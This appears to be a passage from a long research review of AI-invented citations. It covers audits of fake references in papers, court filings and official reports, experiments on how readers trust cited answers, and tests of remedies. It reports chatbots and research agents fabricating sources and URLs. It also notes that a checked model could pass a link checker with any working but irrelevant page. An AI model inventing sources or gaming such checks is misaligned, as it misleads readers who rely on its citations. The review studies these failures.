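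A reader's comment under the Retraction Watch article describes an example of what this leaves out, a materials science paper with at least nine invented references whose DOIs don't work. One is credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith", and the others to similar pairs of common names. The commenter also suspects that publishers' software sometimes attaches a real paper's identifier to an invented reference. That would explain how fakes get working identifiers, but it is only one anonymous reader's theory.

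The two teams also handled doubtful references differently. Topaz told 林 that the hardest technical problem was avoiding false alarms, which would accuse authors of inventing real works. A program that wrongly flagged one real reference in 10,000 would produce about 9,700 false alarms among 97.1 million references, more than twice the number of fakes the team reported. The researchers therefore filtered the results in several stages and checked 500 by hand, of which 91% were fabricated. They did not measure how many fakes they missed. In PNAS, two experts confirmed 85.8% of a sample of 400.

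Ordinary checking software is far too inaccurate for this kind of count. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 71 real references, and the tools wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of them. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, human checkers judged only 30 of 464 suspicious references to be hallucinated. One had a real title and the right venue, but all its authors were wrong. Zhao's method would have accepted it because that method checks only titles.

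The figure in The Lancet is almost certainly too low, and Zhao's could be too high or too low. The upward trend is much more certain than either figure, because each team used the same procedure for every year and a constant rate of false alarms could not produce a rise.

The audits also seem to disagree about where the problem is worst. The PNAS audit found a fabricated reference in 25.6 of every 10,000 physics papers, compared with 11.1 in computer science and 4.3 in chemistry. Zhao found especially high rates in computer science and the social sciences. This may be because computer scientists cite many conference papers and preprints without giving a DOI, and the PNAS audit could not include those references.

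Most papers with fake references have only one or two, but a small group has many. Zhao found that the increase came mainly from papers in which no more than a tenth of the references were unmatched. In The Lancet, 91% of affected papers had only one or two fakes. In PNAS, however, 27 of the 619 affected papers contained more than a third of all the fakes.

Some of that small group may not be careless authors. In The Lancet's data, two names appeared on eleven papers in one surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on topics as unrelated as gene editing and gut bacteria. The Decoder describes this as a sign of a paper mill, a business that produces fake papers for sale. In another case, 18 of the 30 references the team could check in a urology paper were fake, and the fake ones all fitted the paper's narrow subject.

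Review articles, which summarize earlier research and often form the basis of medical guidelines, had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. Topaz attributes the difference partly to reviews' longer reference lists, so a single reference in a review isn't necessarily more likely to be fake.

### References that were fake before chatbots

Authors cited nonexistent works long before chatbots were available. A well-known example is "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton. The publisher Elsevier made it up to show authors how to format a reference. In 2017, the management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing reported that nearly 400 papers cited it. Many of their authors had probably left the sample in a template by mistake.

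The audit in The Lancet also suggests that some fabricated references predate chatbots. Biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, and ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so nearly everything published in early 2023 was written without it. The rate was already about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers at that point, and it stayed there all year. Some of these could be real references wrongly flagged as fabricated, and others could come from paper mills or misconduct.

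Most older citation errors were different. Topaz told 林 that authors used to give wrong page numbers or misreport a finding, but the paper they cited was real. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026), a Polish article on the PNAS audit, warns that authors' own mistakes may explain some of the new cases.

An invented work can start to look real once a paper cites it. The librarian Aaron Tay investigated such "ghost references" and showed that Google Scholar contributes, because it builds records from reference lists as well as from documents. It may create an entry for the invented work with the label "[CITATION]" and no link to any text. If more papers copy the reference, the citation count rises, and someone who searches for the title may see the citations and conclude that the work exists.

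Zhao and colleagues found that entries of this kind, which they could not link to any real publication, had increased steeply since 2024 in all four collections. They accepted a title as real if several papers cited it, so their own method would also miss a fake that enough authors had copied. Anyone checking a reference in Google Scholar should therefore look for the document itself, or at least an abstract on the publisher's site.

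### Invented, misquoted and misdescribed court cases

Opposing lawyers have a strong motive to check the citations in court filings. The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public register, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. At the end of 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the number of cases at 712. By November 23, 2026, the register contained 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

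*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) made the problem famous. Two New York lawyers had used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against an airline. Charlotin records ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misdescribed real cases in their filing. When the other side could not find the invented cases, the lawyers submitted what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, mainly because the lawyers had stood by the false cases instead of correcting them.

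The company LawDistrict sorted 3,609 errors from court filings into the same three kinds, as Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports:

- 53% were cases that do not exist (fabricated sources).
- 26% were real cases that the filing misdescribed (misattributed claims).
- 20% were quotations that do not appear in the opinion.

These percentages cover only the errors that courts notice. A clerk can discover an invented case by searching for its name, but must read a real case to discover that a filing misdescribes it. Misattributed claims are therefore probably more common than the 26% figure suggests. Judges may also be seeing more of the subtler errors. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, a US appeals court, which observed in February 2026 that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law.

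The number of new cases appears to be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and considers the total relatively modest.

The decline may be partly due to delays in adding cases to the register. If the quarterly figures cover the whole register, 1,390 of the 2,334 cases date from 2026 and 944 from earlier years. The register contained about 230 fewer cases than that at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have found many older decisions afterwards. The third quarter is only 59 cases below the second, and late additions could easily close that gap.

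The register can't show how often legal filings contain invented sources, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI or how many errors went unnoticed. It also provides little evidence about how accurately chatbots cite from memory. The legal software company Vaquill analyzed the 1,492 US cases that the register contained in October 2026. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. About four-fifths of the entries for lawyers' cases don't identify the tool. ChatGPT is the most common tool in the rest, but roughly 30 to 40 entries list products made for lawyers. These products normally search a legal database, so some of the errors probably occurred despite retrieval.

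Other registers count cases differently. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 British cases in October 2026 by counting both suspected and confirmed cases.

Judges have made the same mistakes as lawyers. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a temporary order by a federal judge in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent appeal decision, invented passages of the law in dispute and relied on statements from people who do not exist. A law clerk had used an AI tool. The judge called the errors "clerical", but in October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated the later injunction and reassigned the case to another judge.

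### Reports by companies and governments

Consultancy and government reports usually have no peer reviewers or opposing side, so it often takes an outsider to find their false references. In *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full*, Hale (2026) reported in June that a major AI report by KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, was full of AI hallucinations. GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-generated text, warned that hallucinated citations were becoming more common.

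GPTZero benefits from such publicity, so its warning alone is weak evidence of a general rise. But readers can check a cited source themselves, unlike a score from a secret detection method.

The best-known government case is the report on children's health that the US Make America Healthy Again Commission published in May 2025. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies it cited did not appear to exist. The report credited one of them to an epidemiologist who had not written it. The White House spokeswoman described the errors as formatting issues, though a formatting error would not explain a citation to a nonexistent study. The government issued a corrected version. Science reported the response under the headline "Trump officials downplay fake citations in high-profile report on children's health".

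South Korean institutions have responded more severely. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* describes a government-funded study of China's space industry with errors in 17 of its roughly 40 references. The study cited a Chinese policy document on eye health. The journal retracted the study, and its author received a three-year publication ban. Researchers at a state-funded institute for science information withdrew their own paper after 11 of its references turned out to be invented by AI.

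These cases became known because the documents were prominent or someone had a reason to check them. They show that official reports can contain invented sources, but not how many do. An audit on Zhao's scale would be very difficult because government reports and their references are not indexed the way academic papers are.

### Why print gets worse while the newest models get better

Queen and Zou found that the newest large models rarely invent references when asked for a literature review. Both of Topaz's audits show that fabricated references in print were still increasing in early 2026. These findings are compatible, because the number of fakes in print depends on more than the models:

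F = u · n · f · s

- F is the average number of invented references per published paper.
- u is the share of papers whose authors take references from a chatbot.
- n is the number of references they take.
- f is the chatbot's fabrication rate.
- s is the share of fabricated references that survive checking.

Suppose that u rises from 5% to 30% while f falls from 50% to 15%, with n at 5 and s at 5%. Published fake citations would then increase from about 63 to about 113 per 10,000 papers, even though the models fabricated less than a third as often. These figures are invented, since no audit has measured these quantities separately.

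Of the explanations for the rise in nonexistent references, wider chatbot use has the best statistical support. Fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing have more of these references, and the rise began after chatbots became popular. But the signs show only that an author used AI to word the abstract, not to compile the reference list. Haste might also explain part of the link, because a hurried author might use AI more and check references less.

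The evidence that older and smaller models are responsible for fabricated sources is indirect. In the controlled experiments, small models invented far more references than large ones, and UA.News reports that Topaz attributes the problem partly to people using models other than the newest. Many authors plausibly use whatever is free. However, none of the audits recorded which model an author had used, and even the court register usually omits it.

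Publication delay can explain why the newest models have had no visible effect on journals. A biomedical paper published in mid-February 2026 was typically submitted between late July and early November 2025, and its author may have collected the references months earlier. The newest models in Queen and Zou's paper came out as late as September 2026. Most journal papers written with those models can't appear before 2027, so the audits so far don't measure their effect.

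Publication delay is less convincing as an explanation for when the rise began. The Decoder reports that Topaz's team used it to explain why fabricated references did not increase sharply until mid-2024, although ChatGPT was already popular in 2023. But preprints appear on arXiv soon after submission, and Zhao and colleagues found the steepest rise there at about the same time. They suggest instead that chatbots' new search and research assistants encouraged authors to let chatbots assemble whole reference lists. Neither team tested its explanation.

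An author can also add to the count of invented references without using a chatbot, by copying one from an earlier paper. The growing number of unsupported entries in Google Scholar makes this easier.

The decline in court cases, if it is real, fits the delay explanation, because a lawyer can use a new model for a filing the week it is released. But lawyers may also have become more careful after so many colleagues were fined. New data on preprints would be a better test. If the newest models are reducing the number of fabricated sources, the rate on arXiv should fall first and the rate in journals several months later. If both rates keep rising through 2027, wider use, older models and copying will be the more likely causes.

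## Experiments and surveys: what readers do with a cited claim

Most fabricated references in print got past at least one person who could have looked them up. Experiments with readers suggest this happens partly because a citation tends to make an answer slightly more believable, and few readers look at the source.

### How much trust a citation adds

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each participant asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers added zero, one or five citations to each, shown as small numerals. The citations were the top Google results for the text of the answer for some participants, and results picked at random from earlier participants' questions for others.

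Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. After adjustment for demographics, relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones about 0.13. According to the abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random, but the paper does not test that 0.13-point increase, which is small enough to be due to chance. The analysis also treats one person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people, so all these estimates are less certain than they look.

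It isn't clear that irrelevant citations lowered trust either. Random and relevant citations looked the same until a participant hovered over the numeral to see the web address. Participants did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). If those few answers alone created the 0.27-point gap between random and relevant citations, each would have had to lose nearly three points. But when participants checked a random citation, the answer still averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. People who had seen a random citation did not rate later answers lower. Much of the gap may therefore reflect chance differences between the two groups.

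Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues take this as support for the theory that people check what they distrust. But checking could also have lowered the ratings, since participants might have trusted an answer less after seeing an odd-looking web address. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that checking can simply be a routine part of using a chatbot.

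The study recorded mouse movements, so it can't show whether anyone opened a source or what happened if they did. Some of the movements may have been accidental. Of the 101 participants who saw five numerals, 59 hovered over at least one, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw a single numeral, which was a smaller target.

### Bad links that readers did not seem to notice

A much larger experiment, Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), found a smaller effect. It showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI-written answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Adding clickable references raised trust by 0.09 points on a 7-point scale and willingness to share the answer by 0.12. The increase in trust was about 1.5% of the scale's range, compared with about 4% for relevant citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment. The increase was statistically significant for only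 three of the nine questions.

For seven of the questions, the researchers also prepared a version of the answer with one bad reference. The link was broken in five cases and opened an irrelevant page in two. Each participant saw a bad reference in three of the seven answers. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, although a drop of about 0.05 is also consistent with the data. Participants spent the most time on the first answer, but those who saw a bad link there did not trust it less.

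According to the abstract, references increase trust even when they are hallucinated. This is a little strong, because the text of the answer never changed and its other references still worked. The experiment shows that people overlook one bad link among several, but not that an invented source makes them believe a false statement.

The researchers left out the other two questions because Google's original answers already had faulty references. Google's answer to a question about government policy to fight inflation was more public spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation. The title of its source, "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", would have been enough for a reader to see the problem.

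References led participants to spend about six seconds longer on each answer and make 0.33 more clicks. The count includes every click on the page, but even if all the extra clicks opened a source, participants would have opened only about one more source for every three answers.

Opening a cited source seems to help readers judge an answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes an earlier experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that people who verified the sources were better at judging when to rely on the system, though they still sometimes relied on it too much. A citation can therefore raise trust in readers who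 only see it and improve the judgment of those who read the source. A fabricated citation can have only the first effect, unless the reader finds out that the source doesn't exist.

### The effect of stated confidence

Warren and colleagues' own experiment is the closest thing to a 2026 replication, although they collected the data in June 2025. They showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot conversation about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong. For example, the wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Each screenshot had source icons, a sign of high or low confidence, both, or neither.

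People did not trust answers with source icons significantly more than plain answers. This doesn't contradict Li and Aral, because only about 520 people saw each of these two versions, too few to detect an effect as small as theirs.

Signs of confidence had a clearer effect. Participants rated the accuracy of answers marked as high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and low-confidence ones at 3.62. Whether an answer was actually right affected ratings about as much, with right answers rated 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. Participants couldn't follow a link in a screenshot, so many had little besides the label to judge by.

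The researchers then revealed whether the answer was correct. After that, the type of indicator no longer affected trust, while correctness had a very large effect. Wrong answers with high-confidence labels lost the most trust. A confident tone may therefore make users trust a chatbot less, but only if they discover the error.

Li and Aral tested a different signal, highlighting parts of the answers in green where Google had found similar content and in orange where it had found conflicting content or none. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, and participants trusted answers with only orange 0.34 points less than those with both colors. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, orange alone lowered trust by roughly a third of a point and the mixture hardly changed it. No version had only green highlighting, so the experiment did not test high confidence separately,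 although Li and Aral write in the abstract that highlighting reduces trust whether the stated confidence is high or low.

Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, which found that when a model expresses uncertainty in words, it changes how much people trust and rely on the model, but that the effect depends heavily on the phrasing. None of these studies tested hedging about a source, such as "I think there was a Reddit thread about this, but I may have the details wrong".

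### Whether an exact figure is more convincing

It seems plausible that "62% of commenters regretted the purchase" is more convincing than "most commenters regretted it", because an exact figure implies that somebody counted. Nobody seems to have tested this with statistics in chatbot answers.

The closest evidence concerns how chatbots express their own confidence. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, and most preferred a percentage to a label such as "high confidence" because it seemed more exact. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or came from the cited source. One participant assumed that a chatbot reporting high confidence had already checked its answer.

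In the experiment, however, the percentages (85% or 30%) produced the lowest initial trust of all the indicators, significantly below both confidence labels and source icons. People may like precise numbers without trusting them more. But this result may not apply to percentages inside an answer, because those look like evidence, while a percentage that describes the answer's reliability draws attention to the possibility of error.

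In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots that gave more facts were more persuasive. But the researchers varied how much information the chatbots gave, not how precise it was, so the experiments don't settle the question either. A direct test would show people answers that differ only in whether they say "62%", "about 60%" or "most".

### Errors that readers never discover

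In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people learn from experience which chatbots to trust. Participants answered difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. In most conditions the adviser was a language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

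When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently right model persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the right model persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, but the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. Participants generally began with high trust and lost it only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In the fourth experiment, which included feedback, they followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

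The advisers in these experiments did not have to cite anything, but the result probably applies to sources too. A user who never looks up a chatbot's references gets no feedback on them, so a long record of inventing sources may not reduce that user's trust. The experiments can't show how often people would seek feedback, because the researchers told participants not to use Google or textbooks and excluded one who admitted consulting outside sources.

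### How often people check

When researchers watch people use chatbots, they see little checking of references. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but they hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. They still rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5 for most of the systems. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, but the explicit instruction to judge accuracy should have encouraged checking. Clicking would sometimes have revealed a problem, since Rao and colleagues found that 5% to 18% of the links cited by search-enabled systems did not open.

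People describe their habits more favorably. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US adults who used chatbots at least monthly. About 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time, though only 14 people said they always did. Their most common methods were searching online and looking at the sources the chatbot supplied. Both results could be accurate, because someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say they sometimes check.

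The experiments may also underestimate how often people check when the answer matters. Ding and colleagues paid participants a flat $2 and Li and Aral paid a flat $2.40, and nobody lost anything by trusting a false answer. In the survey, 39% said that an important subject prompts them to double-check. But Li and Aral warned participants at the start that some information might be fictitious, which should have made them more suspicious.

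### What researchers say about their own references

Researchers have more reason to check, since their names go on the paper. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, surveyed researchers about this and received 94 valid responses, mostly from people in computer science. Three results look contradictory at first, but the questions covered different things:

| Result | What the survey asked | Answers |
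|---|---|---|
| 87% always verify AI-generated references | Do you still check a reference from an AI tool if every detail looks correct? | 65 of 75 AI users chose an answer meaning "always" |
| 42% paste references without checking | Have you ever copied a BibTeX entry from the internet without checking its content? | 26 of 94 said "rarely" and 13 said "often" |
| 77% of reviewers do not check references thoroughly | Do you explicitly check the reference section when you review a paper? | 18 of 30 skim it and 5 do not check it |

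(BibTeX is a file format for references. The paper's abstract contains another figure of 87%, but that is the share of respondents who use AI tools.)

Xu and colleagues think respondents probably exaggerated their diligence, given the high rate of reported checking and the admitted shortcuts. That is plausible, but the first two answers don't prove it, because they concern references from different places. Someone could check every reference from a chatbot and still occasionally paste an entry from Google Scholar without reading it.

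Checking that a paper exists is also easier than checking what it says. Only 48 of 84 respondents said they always confirm that a cited paper contains the claim they attribute to it, and 13 of the 75 AI users had cited an AI-suggested paper without reading its full text. These habits would let misattributed claims through even if every cited paper were real.

When asked what they look for in a reference list, reviewers most often chose missing related work. Only 2 of the 30 frequently clicked on a DOI to see whether a paper existed, and 24 had never suspected a fake reference in a submission. Because the survey had only 30 reviewers, the true figure among similar reviewers could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%, compared with the 77% reported. The researchers recruited through social media and direct emails, so people already interested in the problem may have been more likely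 to reply.

Even an expert on fabricated references can miss one. An AI app inserted a fake reference into a manuscript by Maxim Topaz, and it got through several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it, according to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*. "I was mortified," Topaz said, adding that he had studied AI for 15 years. He explained that such errors arise when an author writes down a fact and then asks the AI for a citation. The author already believes the claim, so they have little reason to doubt a source that agrees with it.

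## Tests of remedies: declining, recording sources, searching and checking

Few readers look up a chatbot's sources, so most remedies try to catch a false citation before anyone reads it. Developers can train a model to decline when its confidence is low, or to link each fact to the training document it came from. Users can ask the same question several times and keep only the sources that recur. Other remedies use outside material, either by having the chatbot search before it answers or by having a program check the citations afterwards.

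### Training a model to decline

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can use the scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks, in which a wrong answer loses points and "I don't know" does not. Training changes the model's weights, so users don't have to state a rule in their questions.

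Published results usually compare two different models, which may differ in much more than this training, so they give only a rough idea of its effect. The table shows, per 100 questions, how many wrong answers the more cautious system avoided and how many correct answers it gave up.

| Less cautious | More cautious | Test | Wrong answers avoided | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA (OpenAI) | 49 | 2 |
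| o3 | GPT-5 | FACTS (Cheng and colleagues) | 10 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience 1.1 (Artificial Analysis) | about 18 | about 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro, abstaining if two answers disagree | SimpleQA (Kalai and colleagues) | about 19 | 10 |

The o4-mini comparison comes from OpenAI's web summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 out of 100 questions, while o4-mini declined one, and nearly all the extra refusals replaced wrong answers. That is a worthwhile tradeoff, but SimpleQA consists of hard questions. On easier ones, more of the refusals would have replaced correct answers.

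Because of its caution, Gemini 4 Carbon declined or only partly answered about 37 questions in 100, compared with about 10 for Fable 5.1. The two models come from different companies, so we can learn little about the training itself from this comparison.

Declining requests for references helps less than one might hope. Claude Opus 4.8 refused about half of Topaz and colleagues' requests, yet about a fifth of the references it did supply were fake. Naser suggests that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano gave fewer citations because they were trained to cite only when confident, but this is doubtful. Judging by his counts, only about 525 of GPT-5-mini's citations seem to have come from memory, with the rest copied from supplied lists. Most of the 406 citations that failed the stricter test probably came from memory, so perhaps three-quarters of the model's citations from memory failed it.

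### Training a model to state its confidence

A grader can also reward a model for reporting its confidence honestly. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let c be the confidence that the model states, from 0 to 1. One suitable rule is:

reward = y − (c − y)²

Statisticians call the squared part the Brier score. If the model has probability q of being right, its expected reward is:

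q − q(1 − c)² − (1 − q)c²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, c, equals its chance of being right, q, so the reward encourages honest estimates. For a model with a 5% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.0025 if it states 5% and −0.72 if it states 90%.

At c = q the expected reward is q², which is never negative, so training this way gives a model no incentive to decline. It would still name a forum thread at 5% confidence, with a warning attached. This keeps every answer, but readers have to notice the warning, and signs of low confidence had only a small effect in Warren and colleagues' experiment.

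A grader that only compares the answer with an answer key gives full marks to a correct figure attributed to an invented survey. To discourage fabricated sources, the grader also has to check the source, which is much harder to automate.

### Attaching identifiers to training documents

Ordinary training keeps no record of provenance. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to add one:

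1. They created 100,000 short documents, each with facts about two to four invented people. Every fact appeared in only one document.
2. They gave each document an identifier built from the first three letters of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh".
3. They continued the pretraining of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on these documents with the identifiers inserted.
4. They trained the model to answer questions about half of the documents and to add the right identifier after each answer.
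5. They tested it on questions about the other half.

How well the model could cite its sources depended heavily on where the identifier appeared. When it appeared once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model learned the facts but could seldom cite the document. Khalifa and colleagues think the model had linked the identifier to the whole document rather than to individual facts. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and ranked the right document first for 47.3% of those, so it gave both the right answer and the right source about 42% of the time.

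A single identifier at the end also worked reasonably well if the model recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier, but reciting the document makes every answer longer.

Repeating the identifier added about 80% to the training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. The model also needed several copies of each document with the sentences in a different order. With three versions and ten passes through the data, each fact appeared about 30 times in training. A thread that appears once in a large training corpus gets no such repetition, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn its source from one reading.

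During testing, the software allowed the model to write only identifiers that existed, so the model couldn't fabricate a source. When it cited the wrong document, it credited the claim to a real source instead of an invented one.

### From invented biographies to real documents

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, and to fictional documents that the models could not have seen. They used document titles as identifiers because models remembered them better than numbers. Many web pages had poor titles or none, so a language model wrote new ones.

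Their simpler method, passive indexing, puts the title at the end of each document. The model can then cite a passage that it repeats word for word, but it often fails when the answer paraphrases a document or combines facts from several places. Active indexing adds two kinds of practice material:

- **From source to fact.** Another language model picks out the main people, places and ideas in a document. It then writes questions that name the document and ask about them, together with detailed answers.
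- **From fact to source.** The other model combines related documents into new questions and answers, with the title of the supporting document after each statement.

A final round of training teaches the model to cite titles when it answers ordinary questions. As in the earlier experiment, it can choose only from a list of real titles.

The researchers tested versions of the open model Qwen 2.5 with 3 and 7 billion weights. Active indexing improved citation precision, the share of citations that were correct, on every task. The largest gain over passive indexing was 30.2 percentage points, but a model could improve that much and still cite the wrong document most of the time. GPT-4.1 answered more questions correctly than these small models but cited less reliably.

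Performance was still improving when the practice material reached 16 times the length of the original documents. Using that much practice material for a web-scale corpus would be very expensive, so Khalifa and colleagues suggest that a developer could start with sources worth citing.

One task used questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, but the documents to cite were web pages, not the forum's threads. Citing threads would add a practical problem because hundreds of them may have nearly the same title, and each would need a unique name.

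### Keeping only the sources that recur

Users can't retrain a model, but they can compare its answers. Naser found that references were much more likely to be real if several models named them, or if one model named them again when asked the same question:

| How often the title appeared | Share that matched a real work |
|---|---|
| In one model's answers only | 16.5% |
| In two models' answers | 87.4% |
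| In three or more models' answers | 95.6% |
| In one of a model's three runs | 28.6% |
| In at least two of its three runs | 88.9% |

The figure for exactly three models was 91.8%, so the 95.6% depends partly on titles that five or more models named. Either filter requires at least three answers instead of one. Both also discard real works, since about one in six titles that only one model named was genuine.

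Some of the agreement may come from copying. Naser's totals appear to include papers that the models picked from supplied lists, and models that choose from the same list will often pick the same real papers. This could help explain why GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which seem to have the largest shares of copied citations, had 54% of their combined titles in common, while most pairs had 15% to 25%. The two also belong to the same family, which may be the whole explanation. But if the filter figures include copied titles, they overstate how well agreement works as a filter for references from memory.

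The same doubt applies to Naser's classifier, a program that uses only the text of a reference. It distinguished real references from hallucinated ones with an AUC of 0.83 on models excluded from its training data. One clue was "et al.", which appeared in 22% of the real references and 5% of the hallucinated ones. The formatting of some real references may have come from the lists.

Requiring models to agree favors famous works because they appear many times in every model's training data. Suppose three models each have an independent 90% chance of recalling a paper. All three will name it 73% of the time. If the chance is 10%, as it might be for an obscure thread, all three will name it once in a thousand tries. The filter would almost always reject the real thread, and a user who took the rejection as evidence of fabrication would usually be wrong.

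Repeating a question also fails to expose an invention when it is the obvious guess. When Agrawal and colleagues asked GPT-4 three indirect questions about an invented textbook, it gave the same authors each time. Several models could likewise agree that someone on Reddit once asked whether a popular espresso machine was worth the money, because that title is easy to guess.

### Invented addresses in answers that used a search

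Retrieval gives a model real titles and addresses to copy, but chatbots with web search still invent some. Rao and colleagues examined the web addresses that ten systems cited for DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Their test, which counts a failed address as invented if the Wayback Machine has no copy, put the share of invented addresses at 3% to 13%:

| System | Addresses cited | Invented | Dead but once real |
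|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Deep research agents search in many steps and write long reports. Rao and colleagues found that two such agents, Google's and OpenAI's, together invented 10.7% of their web addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary search systems. Google's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the two agents' addresses, so the combined figure mostly reflects its high rate. OpenAI's agent did better than most of the ordinary systems, so the data show a problem with Google's agent rather than with research agents in general.

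The difference is larger for users because of the length of the reports. Google's agent cited about 113 web addresses per question and invented about 15 of them. OpenAI's agent cited about 41 and invented one or two.

The dead links give some evidence of where the addresses came from. A search engine's index is always slightly out of date, so a system that copies addresses from search results should sometimes cite a page that has since disappeared. The Claude models and both research agents did this, but four OpenAI models did not. Those four produced roughly 110 failed addresses between them, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Rao and colleagues suspect that these models wrote some addresses without relying on the search results, though they could not inspect the systems to confirm it.

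Failure rates also varied by subject. In a second set of questions, from 32 academic and professional fields, 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's addresses failed in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. These rates include dead links as well as invented ones.

### Letting the model test its own links

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a small program that checks addresses in much the same way. The models answered 435 questions and could replace bad addresses before finishing each answer. The share of failed addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

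The program could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, mostly because sites blocked it, and the low failure rates exclude them. When the researchers opened a sample of such addresses from their earlier data in a real browser, 11% were dead. Checking also takes time, as Claude went through about four rounds of corrections per question.

A weak model may not benefit much. GPT-5-nano ran the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had flagged, in one case for 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers still failed.

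The program tests only whether a page opens, so a model can pass by replacing an invented address with that of any working page on the same subject, even if the page doesn't support the claim. The experiment did not measure how often this happened.

### Real papers, wrong details

Search does not always prevent invented academic references either. In April 2025, economists repeated their earlier test of ChatGPT on a version of GPT-4o with web search. Economist Writing Every Day's *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* reports that at least a third of the references were not real. The model also cited sites such as Investopedia, although the prompt asked for published papers. Economist Writing Every Day's *Hallucination as a User Error* (2025) reports one reader's objection that the test used only GPT-4o, which the reader considered too weak to use.

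The objection is reasonable, because newer models do better, at least on an easier task. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers. Each model could search the web and had to supply a complete reference. The models invented only 1.8% of the details. Another 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly right and 1.0% belonged to a different paper.

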